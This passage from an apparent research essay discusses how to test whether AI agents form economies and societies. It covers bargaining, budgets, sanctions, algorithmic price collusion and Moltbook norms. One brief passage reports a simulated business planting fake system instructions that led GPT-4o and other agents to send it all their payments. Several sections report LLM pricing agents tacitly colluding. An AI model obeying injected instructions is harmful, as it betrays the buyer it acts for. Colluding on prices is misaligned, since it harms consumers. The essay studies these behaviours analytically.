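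The tester should repeat the run with messages blocked. If the others still reduce their share, they may be reacting to the level of the pool. Varying how much the urgent job is worth also helps. Agents that give way equally for a trivial job and a vital one are being obliging, and would probably do the same for an agent they had never dealt with.

### Changing the outside option

An agent's *outside option* is what it gets if it walks away from a deal. Changing one agent's outside option is a good test of negotiation because it alters only that agent's bargaining position and leaves what is being traded unchanged.

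Suppose that an hour of computing costs a seller $4 to provide and is worth $10 to a buyer. (These numbers are made up.) The two have $6 to share, and with an equal split the price is $7. The tester now privately gives the buyer another offer at $6, from which it would gain $4. In the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, each side first receives what it could have had without the deal, and the two divide the rest equally. The buyer's gain is then

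4 + (6 − 4) / 2 = 5,

so the price falls to $5, and the buyer's share of the gains rises from 50% to 83%. On a rival account, an outside option matters only if it beats what the agent would have got anyway. The seller then has to match the other offer, and the price falls to $6. The accounts differ on how far the price should fall, but on either of them it should move.

The second offer has to be real, so that an agent that walks away can take it. The tester also needs a control, because numbers in a prompt can pull a language model's answers towards them. The tester can show other buyers the same $6 figure as the price of something irrelevant. If their deals also become cheaper, the number, not the bargaining position, caused the change.

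*Project Deal* varied which model did the bargaining, but not the outside options. Anthropic ran the real market and three parallel ones for comparison. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, and the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike for $38. The employees barely noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

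The terms therefore depended on the agents as well as on their owners' wishes. Sellers who had asked for an aggressive style received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for those prices, the instruction to be aggressive made no significant difference.

An outside option is useful only to an agent that compares offers, and the customers' agents in *Magentic Marketplace* often didn't. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues regard this as a severe bias that rewards speed over quality. But taking the first offer would lose nothing if the offers were equally good. A stricter test would make the later offers cheaper and measure how large the price difference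 must be before agents wait for them.

In another part of the study, a business put fake system instructions into its description, telling customers' agents to choose it. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to such businesses. The simulated ledger would record each of these payments as a sale, although the buyer had lost control of the decision and was not really accepting terms.

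### Changing the budget

The last test is whether an agent's choices are consistent across different budgets and prices. Economists call choices consistent if one fixed ranking of the options could explain them all. The simplest check is to multiply every price and the budget by ten. The agent can then afford exactly what it could before, so it should buy the same things.

A stronger check changes relative prices. In this made-up example, an agent has $10 a week for computing hours and database searches:

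| | Price of an hour | Price of a search | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 hours, 2 searches |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 hours, 4 searches |

Each purchase costs $10. In week 1, the agent could have bought the second combination for $8 but chose the first. In week 2, it could have bought the first combination for $8 but chose the second. If its needs were the same in both weeks and it prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of the combinations explains both choices.

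Passing this check once means little, because an agent that divided its money at random would pass 89% of the time. Its choices would contradict each other only if it spent heavily on the more expensive item in both weeks, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. With 25 separate pairs of weeks, its chance of passing every check falls to (8/9)²⁵ ≈ 5%.

An agent may fail this test because its owner changed the task between the two weeks, giving it good reason to change its purchases. It may also fail because it lacks the information to choose well. One employee in *Project Deal* ended up with the same model of snowboard that he already owned, after an interview of less than ten minutes. Consistent purchases indicate that the agent treats its budget as limited, which is what the scarcity condition requires. They do not by themselves show that it trades, since a program with a fixed shopping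 list could also pass.

### Whose economy it is

Agents that pass all of these tests may still be taking part in a human economy. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy *intentional* if someone designed it and *emergent* if no one did, and they call it more *permeable* the more freely it interacts with the human economy.

*Magentic Marketplace* is intentional and almost completely sealed, since its customers, businesses and money were all simulated. The system in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* is also intentional and almost completely sealed. Its agents bid virtual money for the chance to act on a problem, and they earn or lose money according to what they contribute. Such an economy can be a real market for the agents inside it, with scarce money and competing bids, but its existence shows only that people can build one. *Project Deal* was also intentional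 but open, because its agents traded people's possessions for people's dollars.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless people change course, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident and will be highly permeable. They worry that a crisis among agents could spread to people, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents would offer some protection, but it could not seal the economy off entirely, because agents need to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be useful. No single owner can decide how permeable the economy is, since that depends on what all the other owners do.

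The x402 payments, which use dollar-backed tokens and are open to anyone, are the best place to look for this kind of emergent, open economy. But the largest jumps in activity mostly coincide with individual operators starting or stopping a campaign. Payments per account rose from 23 in October 2025 to 920 in December, while the number of paying accounts fell from 175,234 to 46,791. If agents were discovering trade for themselves, we would expect more and more of them to join. When a few operators run large numbers of accounts, the coordination is designed, even if software sends every payment.

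A tester can measure the permeability of the boundary between the agents' economy and the human one by changing a price on one side. If computing becomes more expensive for people and the agents' prices do not react, the agents' economy is at least partly separate. If their prices follow within minutes, the agents are probably trading in the same market as everyone else.

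## Testing for commitments and enforcement

If one agent delivers today and the other pays next week, the first needs a reason to expect the payment. Agents that divide up a job or follow a common rule also need a reason to expect the others to do their part. A tester has to distinguish four things that may all appear in the same log.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
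| The agents have a rule | A text that they can read | – |
| An agent keeps its promise | It keeps the promise when breaking it would pay | Keeping a promise that costs nothing |
| The agents impose sanctions | A cost that follows the breach and would not have come without it | Criticism without consequences |
| The agents enforce the rule | Breaches become rarer because agents are punished or expect to be | A record of many sanctions |

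To test a promise, the tester has to give the agent a reason to break it. In a hypothetical example, an agent promises to leave 20 computing credits for its partner, then receives a job that would earn more if it used them. Suppose 90% of agents in this position leave the credits. The promise made little difference if 85% of agents that promised nothing also leave them, but a large difference if only 30% do. The tester should repeat the test with a partner that is about to depart for good, since an agent may keep its word only because it will need the partner again. The promise must also still be in the agent's context, because an agent that has lost the text cannot knowingly break it.

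A test for sanctions also needs a comparison. If an agent deletes a shared file against the rules and the others stop sending it work, they may be punishing it, or they may have no work left that doesn't need the file. To tell which, the tester can make the same file disappear through a disk fault. If the others stop sending the agent work then too, they are reacting to the missing file rather than the broken rule.

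To test for enforcement, the tester can disable the sanction in a random half of the groups, tell the agents in those groups that it is disabled, and count breaches in both halves. Counting sanctions doesn't show whether they prevent breaches, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, and a group may punish constantly without changing anyone's behavior.

### When a threat is enough

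Game theory gives the conditions under which the fear of punishment alone will hold a selfish agent to an agreement. Suppose that an agent earns 10 a round while everyone cooperates and 15 in the round in which it breaks the agreement. After that it earns 5 a round, because the others stop cooperating for good. Let d be the weight the agent gives to the next round's earnings relative to this round's. It may reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be a next round at all. Cooperating for ever is worth

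10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10 / (1 − d),

and breaking the agreement is worth

15 + 5d + 5d² + … = 15 + 5d / (1 − d).

If we multiply both by (1 − d), cooperation pays at least as well when 10 ≥ 15 − 10d, which means that

d ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5.

If the agents value future rounds less only because the game might end, the threat works as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

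Milder punishment requires more patience. If the others stop cooperating for two rounds and then forgive, the agent gains 5 by breaching now and loses 5 in each of those rounds, so d + d² must be at least 1, which means d must be at least about 0.62. Unreliable detection has a similar effect. If the others notice only half of all breaches but punish those forever, d must be at least 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

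The threat also has to be believable. Punishers usually lose by carrying it out, because they also give up the gains from cooperation. The threat won't deter an agent that expects them to forgive at once.

### Forcing a breach

It is hard to tell whether a group of agents would punish a breach when none has occurred, so economists who study pricing algorithms cause one themselves. These algorithms matter in practice, since *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automatic repricing is widespread on platforms such as Amazon Marketplace, where much of the competition is between programs.

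In a cartel, sellers keep prices high together, although each could gain by undercutting the rest. High prices alone do not prove a cartel exists, because sellers may also overcharge by mistake. To tell the difference, we need to know how the others would react if one seller cut its price.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello made the test well known in 2020 with programs that used *Q-learning*. Such a program tries out actions, keeps a table of how well each has worked in each situation, and increasingly picks the best. Two of these programs set prices for rival firms and learned to keep those prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and this punishment faded over several periods.

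*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains how programs with very little memory return to high prices after a forced price cut. They punish the cut for one period. They cannot record that a punishment is under way, but they have learned to match each other's price and to follow a matched low price with a slightly higher one. As long as both raise their prices together, they continue until they reach the old price.

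The result can depend on market conditions. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports forced deviations in three simulated markets. In a low-demand market, the other agents changed their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. In a medium-demand market, they barely responded, and the deviator kept its gain.

Researchers also differ in what they count as punishment. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) counts any price cut by the rival within five periods, though an ordinary competitor might also cut its price. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) is stricter and weighs the gain from each possible undercut against the losses that follow. In its simulations, the expected losses exceeded the gains for both agents.

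### Punishment or a side effect of learning

Epivent and Lambin objected in 2024 that what looks like punishment may be an artefact of how the programs learn. For example, a forced price cut could put a program in a situation it rarely encountered in training, where the values in its table are unreliable. Because of those values, it might pick a low price and then drift back to familiar ones. An observer would see a price war followed by a reconciliation, although the program had learned nothing about deterring its rival. Calvano and colleagues had examined in a 2023 paper whether algorithmic collusion is "genuine or spurious", and economists still disagree about what the test reveals.

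One useful control is to force an agent to *raise* its price. A rival that punishes undercutting has no reason to respond by cutting its own price, so if it does, it is probably just reacting to an unfamiliar situation. Another control is to test agents that optimize only for the current period. They gain nothing from deterring others, so any apparent punishment must have a different cause.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use short-sighted agents as one of several controls. They also copy a running market, force a price cut only in the copy, and give both versions the same random draws, so that later differences come almost entirely from the cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut and scores 1. Even a firm that only maximises its current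 profit would score 0.29 to 0.44, because a cheaper rival takes some of its customers. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline and the firm that cut its price does not profit from doing so.

By this standard, Q-learning programs punish deviators in the pricing game. They responded with price cuts 1.3 times as large as the deviator's, and the deviator lost money. But in a simulated financial market, similar programs traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, even though rivals did not react when one program was forced to deviate, and the deviation was profitable. Random noise had made bold orders look bad during training, so the programs had stopped trying them. Learning can therefore produce a cartel-like outcome without punishment.

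These results do not fully answer Epivent and Lambin, because a strong response could still be an accident of training. Tran and Yu use the word enforcement for any response that makes cheating unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. That definition is sensible for testing whether cheating is profitable, but finding out whether the agents are holding one another to an understanding also requires seeing what they do after a forced price rise.

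### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The prompts told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. They soon charged more than competing firms would. The August 2026 version adds runs with GPT-5.2, whose prices averaged 1.79 near the end. In that market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and a monopolist would charge about 1.92.

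Fish and colleagues infer punishment from ordinary runs and from changes to the agents' notes. When they replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it raised its price by about 0.04 on average. This is good evidence that worrying about retaliation can keep prices up, but it doesn't show that the rival would retaliate. In ordinary runs, an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, moving by 0.10 for each one-unit change under one prompt and 0.02 under another. Tran and Yu measured 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model that had been told to consider only the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish, so the pattern is weak evidence of punishment.

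The forced price cut was a clearer test. Of the nine prompted models in Tran and Yu's pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished the firm that cut its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet GPT-5.2's prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions, and the data were too noisy to show whether the firm that cut its price lost money. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In the financial market, agents that could send messages mostly proposed acting together, but none of them made threats or responded to a deviation.

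According to the threat calculation, agents will cooperate less if they care less about the future. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The agents may not weigh the future as the theory assumes. But the instruction didn't say how much less later profit was worth, and an agent with d = 0.9 would still have good reason to cooperate in the example above. A better test would be to tell the agents how likely the market is to close after each period, and vary that probability from below the threshold to above it.

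Tran and Yu also trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival. Copies trained against a rival that always matched their last price learned that undercutting was unprofitable and kept prices high, but they never learned to punish. Copies trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a forced 10% price cut was profitable when neither agent had learned to punish, and lost money when both matched cuts.

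Such enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even in those, a price cut of up to 5% was still profitable. But the experiment shows that agents can respond to a threat without being able to make one. If such agents meet only each other, they may keep prices high for a long time even though nothing would stop the first one to cheat. When agents did enforce high prices, they did so themselves, but they had learned to from rivals the researchers chose.

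### Rules and warnings on Moltbook

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They labelled a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted comments with words such as "unsafe" or "risky" as norm enforcement. These comments were more common under instructions than under other posts, and they conclude that the agents practise "selective social regulation". The blogger astral100 (2026) wrote that the agents had "started regulating each other".

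The keywords are too crude to support this conclusion. Many posts contain "use" or "should" without asking anyone to do anything. A post about protecting passwords will contain instructions and attract comments with the word "risky", even from agents that agree with it. Even a genuine warning is a sanction only if it leaves the post's author worse off. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they do not know whether any agent carried out the instructions, and they did not examine whether agents changed what they posted after being warned.

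*Form Without Function* found no evidence of agents enforcing norms. Moltbook lets agents penalize content by downvoting it, but 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, according to an automatic classification, received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The agents also ignored the site's advice on upvoting and on correcting posts that were wrong.

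Warnings also had little chance of reaching their targets. Of the authors whose posts drew comments, 91.4% never commented in the thread themselves, and until about 1 March the checklist that agents followed on each visit had no step for reading replies. Some authors may have read warnings without answering them, so warnings could still have had an effect, but neither study shows that critical replies changed anyone's later behaviour. The site's operator could test this by hiding critical replies from a random half of authors and comparing the two groups' later posts. Comparing the same authors before and after a warning would be misleading, because an agent that has just posted something unusually reckless will probably post something less reckless next, even without a warning.

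The Passau researchers found that agents responded to firm limits from the platform, but some of their evidence is weaker than it seems. From 8 February, Moltbook allowed new agents only three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. On average, they made 3.6 posts, which is more than the limit, and less than one comment, far below the 20 allowed. The cap therefore cannot explain the whole fall, and the agents that joined in those weeks were probably a different kind, more inclined to post than to discuss.

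On 14 February, the site's instructions banned promoting cryptocurrency in its largest community. Posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. However, their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts must have fallen by about 79%. Had the share stayed the same, there would still have been only about 4,700 cryptocurrency posts a day. The share fell further, to 15.1%, in the week before 25 February, then rose to 53.1% after the site introduced a puzzle to verify new posts and relaxed its advice on following other agents. The ban may have worked for a time, but if so, the platform enforced it.

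### Agents that can choose sanctions

Researchers can give agents the power to punish in a laboratory experiment and see whether they use it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into the group's pool. The program multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions then received 20 more tokens each to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

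If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6 of them, so it can save about 15.4 by contributing nothing. But if each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18, which would be enough to deter free riding.

Agents running on GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time, and all of them contributed more than a quarter of their tokens. They rarely punished each other. GPT-4o agents used almost nothing but rewards, and Llama agents punished about six times for every 100 rewards. In the human experiment that the study is based on, people punished 166 times for every 100 rewards.

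Perhaps these agents rarely punished each other because the threat was enough, or perhaps they contribute whatever the rules are. The results for GPT-4o-mini favour the second explanation. Its agents spent about 41% of their time in the group without sanctions, yet they contributed 15 tokens on average and none was a free rider. Forcing one agent to free-ride would help here too, because if the others ignored or rewarded it, there was no threat of punishment.

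Several reasoning models behaved differently. Agents running on o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. One of them argued that contributing nothing was its best option because nothing in its group enforced cooperation. That fits the threat calculation, but the agent had also chosen the group where others could not punish it. All the models are from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current systems, and two of the reasoning models were tested in a single run.

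Punishment can also hit the wrong agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which used a similar game, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Human free riders sometimes punish high contributors in revenge for being punished. Revenge does not explain the models' behaviour, because those with the strongest tendency showed it in the first round, before anyone had been punished, and the punishment an agent received had almost no connection with what it dealt out in the next round. The sanction's name did not explain the pattern either. The ability to punish did not raise contributions at any model size, so the sanctions did not work as enforcement.

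In both experiments, researchers wrote the rules and software deducted the tokens, but the agents decided whom to punish. If punishment had reduced free riding, much of the credit could have gone to the agents, as it does to club members who fine one another under rules someone else wrote.

### Contracts and who stands behind them

A binding contract can work even for agents that care nothing about the future. In the example above, an agent immediately gains 5 by breaking the agreement. If a program holds a deposit of more than 5 from each agent and gives a cheater's deposit to the others, an agent that cheats loses more than it gains, even when d = 0. The agents show some foresight if they choose such a contract, but the program enforces it.

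A tester can check whether agents understand what a contract is for by offering them one version with a deposit and an identically worded version without it. Agents that understand the difference should choose the deposit mostly when the temptation to cheat is large. If they honor both versions equally often under a strong temptation, they are keeping their word for some reason other than the deposit. The program enforcing the contract must also be able to detect a breach. It can check whether a payment arrived, but it may not be able to tell a careful report from a careless one.

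People can also enforce agents' agreements. In Anthropic's office market, no agent could have made an employee hand over a folding bike. If the employee had refused, other people would have had to resolve the dispute.

Human law also acts on an agent's owner. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". An owner who fears a fine may rewrite the prompt or replace the agent, which can make breaches rarer even if the agent has no information about the law. This would be enforcement by a human institution, so it would not show that the agents have their own.

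If a rule might have several enforcers, as with the hold and veto rules that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, a tester can remove them one at a time. In some groups the software stops blocking forbidden actions, in others the agents can no longer punish breaches, and in others the agents learn that no person will review the logs. Breaches should increase most in the groups that lost the most effective enforcer.

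## What the absence of contracts, prices or enforcement shows

A tester may look for contracts, prices and sanctions among agents and find none. Whether this result counts against the claim being tested depends on how many the search could have missed and whether the agents needed any.

### How much a zero rules out

Suppose that agents broke a rule n times and the tester saw no sanction. If agents punish a share r of breaches, and the breaches are independent, the chance of seeing no sanction is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

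r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 300 breaches with no punishment, the upper limit on the punishment rate is about 1%, so sanctions are rare at best. After only five, the limit is about 45%, so the agents might punish almost half of all breaches. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. They often approximate the limit as 3/n, where n is the number of observations. This works well when n is above about 30, but would give 60% for five observations.

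*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, and how many patients the researchers observed and for how long. The same questions apply to a search for sanctions among agents. If a log search recognises only one sanction in five, the limit after 300 breaches rises from 1% to 5%. Breaches that resemble one another also provide less evidence. If three agents committed all 300, and the others always treat the same agent in the same way, the tester effectively has three observations, and the limit is 63%.

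How strongly the absence of contracts, prices or enforcement counts against a claim depends on how many instances we would expect to see if the claim were true. Suppose one view is that agents punish one breach in ten, and the rival view is that they punish none. The chance of seeing no sanctions after five breaches is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% if the first view is right and 100% if the rival is, so the result favours the rival by only 1.7 to 1. After 50 breaches with no sanctions, the ratio is about 190 to 1.

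In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only where researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations but still argue from absence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. It is reasonable to treat five unpunished breaches the same way. They settle very little, but they are a reason to check whether the log would have recorded a sanction.

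Readers can also mistake the cause of an accurate zero. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, two of four agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. They had a store for notes but were not told that anyone else used it. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash never read one another's entries in 100 runs, which puts the true rate below about 4%. But when the researchers placed the missing results in the store beforehand, both agents found them and answered correctly in all 50 runs. The agents could use a shared record, but in the first 100 runs they had no entries from one another to read because they had written none.

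### What a search can miss

Enforcement that works leaves few breaches to observe. In a hypothetical example, agents have 10,000 chances to break a rule and do so five times, without any visible consequence. The rule may be unenforced and few agents may have a reason to break it, or punishment may follow 40% of breaches and deter nearly every agent. The log is consistent with both explanations, so the tester has to force breaches, as in the experiments with pricing programs. It takes 59 forced breaches without a response to conclude, with 95% confidence, that punishment follows fewer than 5% of breaches.

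The tester may also be searching the wrong record. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* examined 2.19 million Moltbook posts and found that 62.8% were commands for handling tokens, mostly for creating them, rather than conversation. A separate website reads these posts and credits the tokens, which agents can then claim on a blockchain. Someone who searched the discussions for talk of trade would have missed most of this activity, and evidence that a token had been transferred would be on the other website or the blockchain. Creating tokens isn't enough to make an economy, though, because it doesn't involve exchange.

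The same mixture exaggerates the lack of conversation on Moltbook. In this data, 72% of posts received no comment, but that figure includes commands to create tokens, which need no answer. Among posts written in ordinary language, 61.3% received at least one comment.

Sometimes the tester's own software discards the evidence. When a second researcher rebuilt the shared-store experiment, the new program accepted an agent's reply only if it contained only a command in a fixed format. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before the command, and the program discarded all 50 of the model's runs. A slightly more tolerant program would have parsed 308 of the 309 rejected replies. With such a program and the original prompts, the same model's agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs.

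Agents may also have contracts, prices or sanctions that a search for those words does not catch. If they regularly swap one hour of computing for two database searches, that rate is a price, even if nobody states it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, lists warnings, slower service, suspension, removal and loss of a deposit as possible sanctions. Slower service might appear in a log only as longer gaps between replies.

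*MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 Moltbook communities where agents discussed the token commands but the commands had not spread. In 30 of them, agents complained about the commands. A keyword search for enforcement would probably miss these complaints, but they show only that agents objected verbally, not that they imposed sanctions.

It also helps to specify which institution is missing, because agents can lack courts and still be subject to enforcement. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares agents on the internet to a city that has police but no courts. After the breach of Moltbook's database, for example, the agents had no way to appeal or seek a remedy.

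### The argument that absence refutes the claim

If the search was good enough to establish that the agents have no exchange, binding agreements or sanctions, then they do not have an economy, because an economy requires the exchange of something scarce.

Consider two agents that earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 3. Whatever its partner does, each agent earns 1 more by not cooperating, so two agents that pursue their own earnings end up with 1 each. A promise does not change this if an agent can break it without penalty. We also can't assume that agents will choose to punish cheats because, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, punishing reduces the punisher's own earnings and each agent would rather leave it to the others. This argument implies that cooperation without enforcement is either accidental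 or temporary.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) support this experimentally in *CoopEval*. They had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games with this kind of conflict, and told each to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models earned 7%. They earned 80% when they could agree on binding payments to one another. They earned 59% without any contract when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but in theory that cooperation also depends on the threat of retaliation.

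The researchers then simulated a population in which more successful models replaced the others. With contracts or repeated play, earnings rose to about 99% or more. Without any such arrangement, they fell to 2% as less cooperative models replaced the more cooperative ones. If owners replace agents that earn too little, cooperation without such arrangements should disappear over time.

The argument assumes that the agents' interests conflict and that the agents act on those interests. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the payoffs and the prompt guaranteed the conflict. But agents do not always act on a conflict. In the public goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, human contributions decline over ten rounds, but those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at every size tested, and the models did not defect in a round they knew was the last. These are small,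 older models that do not seem to revise their expectations during the game. Such agents can keep cooperating without sanctions, but they do so out of habit and would do the same in any group.

### Coordination that needs none of these

Agents that gain nothing by breaking ranks do not need to be held in line. The simplest case is the coordination game that Schelling studied, in which both players want to meet and only have to find the same place. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on such problems without letting them communicate. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

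CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of players and mⱼ the number who chose option j. If ten agents divide 6, 3 and 1 among three of five options, CI is (30 + 6 + 0) / 90 = 0.4, twice what random choice would give.

The models agreed with one another more than people did when players were told only to pick an answer. The models' lead narrowed when players were told to coordinate with a partner, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Agreement under the first instruction cannot come from thinking about a partner, so much of the models' success probably reflects shared habits. That success would not show that the models form a society or an economy, or that they share an objective, because the players never influence one another.

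Agents can coordinate even when their interests only partly coincide. In an example from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two agents both choose option A without communicating, which earns one of them 3 and the other 2. If they had randomised as game theory's mixed solution prescribes, they would often have chosen different options and earned an average of 1.2 each. But common interests do not guarantee success. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the stag hunt, both players do best by going after the larger prey together, yet GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach that outcome.

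To test whether agents coordinate because their interests coincide, the tester can calculate what each agent would gain if it alone departed from the arrangement. If no agent would gain, the absence of sanctions is not evidence against coordination. The tester can then offer one agent a private reward for departing. If only common interest held the arrangement together, it should break down.

Agents whose interests differ can also coordinate because somebody directs them. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. Within a firm, a worker usually changes departments because a manager told him to, not because pay has risen in the other department. Coase answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for every job, and that direction avoids many of them. A program that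 assigns jobs to fifty agents also coordinates by direction, and it needs even fewer contracts than a firm because its agents cannot resign.

The tester can tell whether a director is coordinating the agents by changing the director's orders and, separately, the rewards for different jobs. In a firm of this kind, the agents' work should change with the orders and not with the rewards. If a person appointed the director, the coordination is designed, but agents can also choose a director themselves. In another version of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the agents proposed mediators with public plans, voted for one and could then let it choose their moves. This arrangement gave them 70% of the possible gain.

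Agents don't need direction if they can see from the work itself what to do next. An ant that has found food leaves a scent trail on its way back, and other ants follow and strengthen it. Biologists call this *stigmergy*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as places where AI agents coordinate in this way. According to *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), the theorist Francis Heylighen divided the process into an agent, a medium, a trace and a rule linking traces to later actions. A tester can look for these four parts.

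The shared-store experiment contains all four. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both then had to submit the product of the two sums, 1,326. Each agent wrote its own sum in the store, looked again, found the other's and submitted the right answer. Pairs running on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when the second researcher ran the experiment. When each agent had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, no pair succeeded.

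The rule linking trace to action came partly from the prompt. Without the words "check your workspace again before submitting", only one of the 100 pairs across the two versions succeeded. The experiment shows that agents can coordinate without contracts, prices or sanctions, and even without knowing that they have partners. It doesn't show that they meant to help one another, which the paper does not claim to measure.

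Some rules also hold without enforcement because breaking them leaves the rule-breaker worse off. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as regular solutions to recurring coordination problems, which people follow because they expect others to. If everybody else drives on the right, the risk of a crash is reason enough to do the same, even without a fine. AI agents could keep to a file format or an order of speaking for the same reason.

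In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, an agent that departs from an established name ends up 150 points worse off, because it misses a gain of 100 and loses another 50. The game's scoring imposes this penalty, not the other agents. To test whether the payoffs alone sustain the convention, a tester could offer an agent a bonus for using a different name once. If they do, the agent should refuse a bonus of 100 points and accept one of 200. If it also refuses 200, habit, an instruction or fear of the others' reaction must also be influencing its choice.

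Anthropologists have described exchange without stated prices and order without a state. Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that gifts in many societies look voluntary, but people are obliged to give them, accept them and give in return. E. E. Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer* (1940) describes a people in what is now South Sudan who had no government. A mediator could help settle a feud but could not impose a settlement. Fear of revenge by a victim's relatives still restrained people, so the Nuer had sanctions even though no official enforced them.

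AI agents could exchange gifts without contracts, prices or enforcement if they remembered who had helped them and had something scarce to give. To check, the tester can have a randomly chosen agent give computing credits to another, and later see whether the recipient, when it has credits to spare, favours that agent over strangers. If the return depends on the gift, the exchange has unstated terms.

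Some evidence suggests that models are poor at indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, models changed partners every round but could see one another's records. They earned only 23% to 32% of the possible gain, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. These models were told to maximise their own points, so agents with other instructions might cooperate more.

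### Which absences matter for which claim

If the tester has searched the records where transfers would appear and found no exchange, the agents don't have an economy of their own, though they may still buy and sell as a unit, like a firm. The absence of prices is weaker evidence against an economy, because agents can barter or give gifts, but both are hard to sustain among many agents that want different things. The absence of contracts and enforcement doesn't matter for swaps completed on the spot, but it makes lasting trade less likely when one side delivers first and the other could profit from cheating.

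The absence of prices and written contracts is irrelevant to whether a group of agents forms a society. The absence of sanctions is also irrelevant when each agent benefits from following the group's convention. It weakens the claim that the group is a society when following a rule requires agents to give something up, but it doesn't settle the question, because agents may follow a rule simply because they expect one another to. The claim fails if none of the group's supposed rules changes what its members do.

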